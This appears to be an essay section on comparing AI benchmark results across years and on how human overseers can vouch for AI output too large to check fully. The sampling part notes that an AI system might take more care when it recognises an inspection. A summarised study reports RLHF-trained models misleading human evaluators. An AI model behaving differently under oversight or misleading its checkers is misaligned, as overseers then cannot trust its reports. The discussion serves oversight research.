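Another approach is to freeze the rubric, keeping the same criteria, points and pass mark from year to year. But graders may still come to read the same words differently, as some of the developers did in the study by Shankar and colleagues. A frozen rubric also leaves out faults that nobody had thought of when it was written. Under First Proof's June rule, a correct proof that copies another mathematician's argument without credit would pass every year. Keeping the rule fixed makes scores easier to compare, but a journal editor wouldn't want to use them.

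A frozen model grader, with the same model, instructions and settings each year, solves the problem of changing interpretation because it treats the same text the same way, apart from any randomness in its output. Its error rates can still change if newer systems write more convincing wrong answers. A grader that was good enough for the systems of 2025 may miss most of the errors in work from 2027. Developers may also train their systems against a grader that stays the same for long enough, and the company that provides the grader's model may retire it.

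Experts can check the frozen grader each year on a fresh sample, but they will apply their current standard. If they disagree with the grader more than they used to, either its error rates have risen or their standard has changed. Telling which has happened again requires anchor items.

### Linking one test to another

Exam boards have long faced this problem. They can't set the same paper every year because students would learn the answers, so they may reuse some old questions in a new paper. If this year's students do better than last year's on the shared questions, they are probably better prepared. If they do equally well on those but worse on the rest of the paper, the new questions are probably harder than the ones they replaced.

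The shared questions have to be equally difficult in both papers, and changing their order or timing can affect how difficult they are. In 1986 the US National Assessment of Educational Progress found that reading scores at ages 9 and 17 had fallen by an implausible amount in two years. The test's designers had reused old questions but changed their order and timing. Two years later they gave the old and new booklets to comparable groups of students. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick, who studied the results, concluded that the changes to the booklets accounted for much of the apparent fall.

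Epoch AI uses linking for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, even though no model has taken every benchmark. In its equation, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), where *x* = *α*(*C* − *D*)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the known scores.

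Suppose *α* is 1, and an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark while a newer model scores 88%. The newer model is then two units more capable. If it scores 27% on a harder benchmark, that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above the model's capability. A third model that has taken only the harder benchmark and scores 50% must be three units more capable than the old model, so we can predict that it would score about 95% on the old benchmark. We can compare the old and third models because the newer model took both benchmarks.

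This works only if the old benchmark still measures the same thing. If its answers have leaked into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, newer models will look more capable than they are. If someone corrects the answer key, the corrected version is effectively a new benchmark. Very high scores also make poor links, because a rise from 99% to 99.5% counts as much on this scale as a rise from 50% to 67%, so a few faulty questions could badly distort the comparison. A single number also can't show that a model has improved at mathematics but not at law.

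AI researchers have one advantage over exam boards, which can't give a new paper to the students of 1984 as they were then. Researchers can give a new test to an old AI model for as long as someone keeps it running.

### METR's old models on new tasks

In January 2026, METR re-measured old models on a larger set of tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains how METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon. METR observes or estimates how long a person would need for each task, and the model typically attempts each task eight times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person would need, and the horizon is the time at which that chance is 50%.

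Human time therefore plays the role that difficulty plays in Epoch's equation. Linking is still necessary, even though a four-hour task is a four-hour task in any test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that changing the tasks greatly affects the estimates. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and also changed the software it used to run the tests. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%.

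The measured ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4, even though none of these models had changed. This is probably because tasks that take a person equally long aren't equally hard for an AI system, so the result depends on which tasks of each length are in the suite. The change of software may also have contributed.

The trend since 2023 also became steeper. The horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one, which means it grew 4.6-fold a year on the old suite and 6.9-fold on the new. METR says the new figure is within the margin of error, so the two suites are consistent, but the difference shows how imprecise the estimated trend is.

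If METR had measured only new models on the new suite and kept its old figures for GPT-4, it would have mixed two scales. The figure for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% on the new suite, so keeping the old figure would have made the progress since then look less than half as large. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the two series separately, so a reader can compare models within either one.

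The estimates changed again in March, this time because of a correction to the statistical analysis, not a new set of tasks. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% reduction would more than cancel the 11% rise for Opus 4.5. One of the main researchers at METR (2026) had already warned, in a note on the measure's limitations, that many people overstate its precision.

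Re-measuring old models also can't help once the best models pass almost every task. The best models' horizons then depend on a handful of very long tasks, which makes comparisons with older models unreliable. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

### "Two more problems"

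First Proof has no such link between its rounds. It reported in October that ProofCouncil and the underlying OpenAI model each answered two more problems correctly than in June. But the problems were all new, and much else had changed since the first round in February.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of the human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | The participants | First Proof | First Proof |
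| Official grades | None | Four grades, from "essentially flawless" to "reject" | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
| Effect of a wrong answer | No official score | Fails, like a missing answer | Can score below zero, while a missing answer scores zero |

The February results can't serve as a starting point, because Abouzaid and colleagues wrote at the time that their questions shouldn't be considered a benchmark, and the companies that claimed successes had applied their own standards.

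The claim is right at least for OpenAI's model by itself, which went from five correct answers in June to seven in October. For the ProofCouncil harness, it holds only if problem 6 counts as solved in June. Errors in OpenAI's service kept ProofCouncil from answering that problem. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have earned the same grade as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose solution was essentially flawless, because ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. This would explain why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best June score as "six or seven" out of ten.

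OpenAI's entry also changed, from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June to GPT-6 Astra in October, and ProofCouncil switched to newer models. The claim therefore compares the systems available on two dates, each tested on a different set of ten problems. It doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra would have solved two more of June's problems, or that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have solved five of October's.

October's problems may well have been harder. A longer page limit allows problems with longer proofs, though a long proof isn't always harder to find than a short one. First Proof had set the five-page limit in February because of the technical limitations of AI systems at the time. The organisers also tried June's candidate problems on several current models with a 30-minute time limit, and none solved any of the final ten. If the organisers raise the difficulty as AI improves, the number of correct answers will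 understate the improvement.

Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness on both sets, and it solved eight problems in each within the time limit. For October it used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the equal scores are weak evidence that October's problems were harder. But the number of agents also changed, and AI models did the grading. For October, the graders only compared the results with the published answers and didn't review the proofs.

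The new scoring may matter less than it seems. Both rounds counted correct proofs as correct however bad their citations, and GPT-6 Astra answered every problem, so it didn't lose any correct answers by declining to submit them. But the pass mark for a proof with a small gap changed. In June, such a proof passed if any specialist could fix it, while in October it passed only if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Referees would have to grade the same proofs both ways to establish whether the two rules are equally strict.

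Luck could also account for the gain. If both sets were equally hard and each OpenAI model had a 60% chance of solving each problem, the later model would solve at least two more than the earlier one about a quarter of the time. The result fits the other evidence that OpenAI's models improved at mathematics in 2026, but it's weak evidence by itself and doesn't show how large the improvement was.

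Anchor items would be awkward for First Proof because each referee is a specialist. A referee invited to judge October's problem in dynamics may be unable to grade June's proof about matroids. It would be easier to give an old model the new problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten answers cost $117 in June. If the model is still available, it could produce another ten, and grading them would take 20 to 30 referee reports. October's reviewers did compare the open-weight system with older models, and judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. The press release doesn't describe their method, so we can't use the comparison to link the rounds.

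### Has anyone regraded old AI work?

No published study seems to have had experts regrade an earlier year's AI work, blind and mixed with newer work, to measure how much their standard had changed. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

Samuel Läubli and his colleagues regraded machine translations from earlier the same year, but they used different graders and a different test. The audits of FrontierMath and *Humanity's Last Exam* rescored models against corrected answers, which shows the effect of correcting the answer key but not the effect of experts becoming stricter or more lenient.

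In METR's study, software maintainers judged patches from older and newer models blind and in the same period, so we can compare the models at one standard, as with the 40% and 62% in the example. But no maintainer had graded the older models' patches when those models were new. Without an equivalent of the original 60%, we can't calculate how much the maintainers' standard had changed.

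## What can human overseers vouch for when there is more work than they can check?

An overseer who vouches for work tells other people they can rely on it. If AI systems produce more than anyone can check, overseers have to say something weaker. They might say that a random sample contained no serious errors, or that someone has checked the claims a decision depends on.

### 722 manuscripts at First Proof's pace

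In June 2026, First Proof used 30 referees for 39 solutions. At that ratio, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would need about 555 referees. That is probably too low, because each team of three in June read about four solutions to the same problem and had to learn the problem only once. OpenAI's manuscripts cover 372 problems, which would need 1,116 referees at three per problem. The manuscripts can also be much longer. OpenAI's paper on the zeta function has 199 pages, whereas the human proofs of June's problems had at most eight.

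Lean certificates reduce the load because a referee only has to read the formal statement of a certified result. If 42% of the problems have complete certificates, the remaining problems, about 216, would need about 650 referees.

The June referees met for two days, so 555 referees would do 1,110 days of work in total. If half their time were free, 55 mathematicians could do that in about two months. But they would have to know the right fields and start again with the next release. OpenAI's agents took only 105 hours to find and formalise the Navier–Stokes proof.

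Software companies have a similar problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If a project takes 80 hours to write and 20 to check, making the writing instant would make the whole project only five times as fast.

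Journals also have more submissions to check. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites company figures showing that submissions rose in 2025 by about 20% at Elsevier, to more than 4.2 million, and by more than 30% at Springer Nature. In data from one large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, but the total they accepted rose slightly because the number of invitations more than doubled.

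### Why cheaper papers could mean less verified knowledge

Achim built a mathematical model of peer review with three kinds of actor:

- Researchers know how good their own work is. They choose its *scope*, meaning how ambitious and extensive the submission is, and they want reviewers to verify its contribution.
- The editor sees the scope but not the quality, and decides in advance how deeply reviewers should examine submissions of each scope.
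- Reviewers volunteer their time, and offer more of it when they expect an hour of reviewing to establish more knowledge.

Scope helps the editor because weak researchers find it costly to imitate ambitious work. Suppose a weak researcher would gain the equivalent of ten days' work by getting the review meant for stronger submissions, but the larger project would take her twelve extra days. She won't bother. If AI cuts the extra work to three days, she will. She stays with the assignment meant for her only while

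gain from the stronger assignment ≤ extra cost of producing it

The editor could demand four times as much extra scope, which would once again take her twelve days, but reviewers would have to examine all of it. The editor could instead make imitation less attractive by giving strong work less scrutiny and weak work more. Both responses use reviewers' hours less productively.

Achim proves that once papers are easy enough to produce, making them easier still never increases verified knowledge or the time reviewers offer, and may reduce both. This holds even if the editor always makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers also offer less time when they see it achieving less, which adds to the loss. For example, suppose 1% more reviewer time yields 0.5% more verified knowledge. Under the model's simplest cost curve, a loss that would be 3% if reviewer time stayed fixed becomes about 4%. The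 decline can stop if the editor starts treating all researchers alike.

If the editor could observe quality directly, making papers easier to produce would never reduce either quantity. The loss therefore comes from the editor's lack of information about quality, not from the number of papers, since the model keeps the number of researchers fixed. A large increase in submissions would be an additional problem.

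Achim doesn't estimate how easy papers must become to write before the decline begins, so we can't use the model to judge whether journals have reached that point. Achim also assumes that AI makes papers easier to write without making them easier to check. That is doubtful in mathematics, where AI can already find errors and produce Lean proofs. Achim shows that better checking tools would increase both verified knowledge and reviewer time, so the overall effect depends on whether writing or checking improves faster.

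There is some evidence that sophisticated writing is becoming a less useful signal for editors. A 2025 study that Achim cites found that manuscripts with more sophisticated writing were more likely to be published if they were human-written, but less likely if they were written with AI help.

### Verification debt

In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) define *verification debt* as the checking that someone still has to do before others can rely on a claim. An untested idea in a notebook becomes a debt only when somebody bases an experiment, another claim or a decision on it. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) uses the term more broadly for the backlog that grows when new claims arrive faster than researchers can process them. The narrower definition is more useful to an overseer, because many unchecked papers will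 never affect anyone.

The 62-page proof in OpenAI's October release relies on two other papers that are also unconfirmed. If each of the three independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 73% chance. Confirming the two underlying papers would raise that to 90% and help anyone else who wanted to use them.

The debt metaphor is imperfect because a borrower knows how much they owe, whereas an unchecked claim may turn out to be true and cause no trouble. Celik and Al-Hashimi accept that research would stop if scientists had to verify everything. They propose *decision gates*, points at which someone must check the claims that the next important step depends on, or a named person must accept the risk of going ahead. These gates let an overseer say exactly which claims remain unchecked, though they don't add reviewers. Celik and Al-Hashimi haven't tested the proposal,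 and they warn that a check recorded as done may have been superficial.

### Three hundred items without a serious error

Sampling lets an overseer say something about work that nobody has read. Suppose an overseer picks 300 reports at random, checks them, and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰

At an error rate of 1%, that chance is just under 5%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This assumes the checker never misses an error. If the checker finds only 60% of errors, the sample shows only that fewer than about 1% of reports contain errors the checker would find. The upper limit on the overall error rate is then 1% divided by 0.6, or about 1.7%.

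| Reports checked, with no serious error found | Upper limit if the checker finds every error | Upper limit if the checker finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

An overseer needs a sample of about the same size whether the system has written 10,000 reports or ten million. At an hour per report, one person can check 300 in about eight weeks. The overseer can then vouch for the error rate but not for any particular report, and a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100,000 bad reports in ten million.

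An overseer can estimate what share of errors a checker finds by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the checker reports. But planted errors may be easier to find than the system's own. The estimate would then be too high, and an upper limit on the system's errors based on it would be too low.

Sampling also works less well when errors cluster. Suppose 50 of 10,000 reports concern one unusual type of contract, and all 50 are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.5%, and a random sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. Overseers who found no errors in that sample would be right to think the overall rate is low, but they would miss that every report on that type of contract is wrong.

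Clustering is an even bigger problem if the overseer checks whole batches for convenience. If reports in the same batch tend to share the same fault, the overseer learns little more from 300 reports in three batches than from three reports. Three clean reports are compatible with an error rate as high as 63%.

The calculation also holds only if the system works the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If it can recognise an inspection and takes more care during one, a clean sample is evidence only about inspected work. Overseers can reduce this risk by choosing the sample after the work is delivered, so that the system has no sign, while working, of which items will be checked. Even then, the result doesn't cover a new version of the system or a new kind of task.

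### Approval without correctness

Checkers may also find fewer errors because of how developers train the model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. This training could make the first model's outputs more convincing without making them more accurate.

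In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. For the questions, they used general preference ratings from a public chatbot site and ratings of answers to this kind of question. For programming, they rewarded the models during training for passing the two simplest tests. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

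| | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's programs were barely more correct after it was trained, and the students checking them caught 52% of the wrong ones, down from about 70%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program. If checkers like these reported no errors in 300 programs, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1.4% before training and 1.9% after it. The trained model wrote more tangled programs, and its wrong ones could pass every test that a student wrote.

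*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR blog post, reports serious problems with that paper's experiment. In the question-answering task, the reward model was never given the passage. The model in training was given such a short extract that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

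The critics reran the version with general ratings, using full passages, a newer model and some other fixes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they went back to incomplete passages but kept the newer model, accuracy was lower than with full passages, but it didn't fall during training as the reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the particular model as well as the missing text. The critics didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions, but they found that the programming task cut off roughly a third of its prompts and that its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

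Wen and colleagues told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators can't read everything either. They don't mention this in their paper, where they present the training as standard practice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It is more relevant to work that graders can't judge, because training can't reward correctness if nobody can recognise it. The critics themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

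### Do checkers lose their skill?

People who leave work to AI might lose the ability to check it, and beginners might never acquire it. There is little direct evidence on this. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. As they point out, the result doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. The workers may have been complacent, or they may sensibly have saved their effort for tasks that AI does badly.

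A 2025 study of colonoscopy comes closer to measuring the skill itself. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the drop.

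Finding a growth on a screen is also quite different from finding a false lemma. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest a suitable way to test researchers, by removing the AI and seeing whether they can still explain, apply and revise their work. Finding out whether beginners who start with AI become good checkers would also require following them for years.

### Anthropic's index of automated research

Outsiders find it especially hard to check claims about AI research inside AI companies. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that we need direct evidence from within the companies. That seems right, but it means the company making the claim also holds the evidence.

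In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

We can apply the earlier correction for an unreliable checker if we treat the index as a share of tasks. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the tasks that Claude led but also wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the others. A reading of 26% would mean Claude really led 20%. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with 20% of the others instead, the true figure would be about 9%.

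The February figure of under 1% makes errors that large less likely, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 10% of human-led tasks would have reported about 10% or more. If the same rater assessed both months with the same error rates, the rise must be mostly real. But its error rates may have changed, for instance if Claude now contributes to nearly every task, making it harder to tell who led. An outside evaluator could estimate the August figure to within about five percentage points by grading 300 randomly chosen tasks from that month. Regrading some February tasks as anchor items would show whether the meaning of "leads" had changed.

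METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR thought Anthropic's survey of how people used its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and broad questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR added that the argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

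The review came out in May and, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Even a careful outside review can therefore be out of date for the most capable model by the time anyone reads it.

### Who pays for the checking?

The main proposals differ in who bears the cost and in what an overseer could honestly say afterwards.

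| Proposal | Main cost | What an overseer could say |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Expert time, and access to confidential records | "I chose the sample and saw the original evidence." |
| Review scaled to the stakes | Less important work gets little or no checking | "Someone has checked the claims this decision depends on." |
| Authors make their work checkable | Authors' time or computing power | "A program checked the proof, and I checked the statement." |
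| Slower release | Useful work arrives later | "We finished the planned checks before release." |

*Embedded outside evaluators* work inside a company but don't answer to it. Anthropic committed to having them in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. They could, for example, draw their own sample of tasks for Anthropic's index, which a reader of a published report can't do. But few people are qualified, and the evaluators rely on the company for access. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to publish, as METR did for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, can vouch for much less than one who doesn't.

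Zong and Zhang propose a scoring rule for scaling review to the stakes. To get a check's priority, they multiply the claim's uncertainty, its importance, how neglected it is, how well the checker's expertise fits, how independent the checker is, and how much the check would add, then divide by the expected cost. If two checks are otherwise equal, the one whose claim is a fifth as uncertain but ten times as important gets twice the priority.

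Multiplying the factors gives a score near zero to a claim that everybody trusts, however much depends on it, so a convincing error could go unchecked. An overseer could reduce this risk by spending some of the checking time on a random sample of claims.

Zong and Zhang also want each record to state how deep the check went, so that twenty quick endorsements don't look stronger than one detailed audit. Someone who looked up one citation can vouch only for that citation. Someone who ran a paper's code can say that it produces the reported results, and someone who gathered new data can say whether the finding holds elsewhere.

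Making authors do more of the work seems fair when they have AI systems to do it. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra for 17 hours to produce a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof, which saved referees far more time than that. Most fields have nothing like Lean, though. Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve the problem, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse systems as long as journals reward plausible papers. In October 2025 the preprint site arXiv began accepting computer science survey articles only if they had passed peer review. This protects the site's readers, but it moves the checking to journals without making the articles easier to check.

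Authors could also pay a submission fee. Achim finds that a flat fee doesn't help an editor distinguish strong work from weak, because it adds the same amount to the cost of every submission. In a version of Achim's model with two types of researcher, a fee that rises with scope can restore the outcome the editor would reach by observing quality directly. Such fees would be harder on researchers with little funding. Paying reviewers by the hour wouldn't guarantee careful reviews.

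Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time to check the work. OpenAI held back its Yang–Mills proof for two weeks while five physicists examined the formal statement, but no other outsiders could look for mistakes during that time.

A delay also can't fix a permanent shortage of checkers. Suppose a team can check 100 reports a week but receives 150. After ten weeks it has 500 unchecked reports, and holding each report back for a month doesn't reduce that number. To vouch for all of them, the team would have to receive fewer reports, check them faster, or accept a lower standard of checking.
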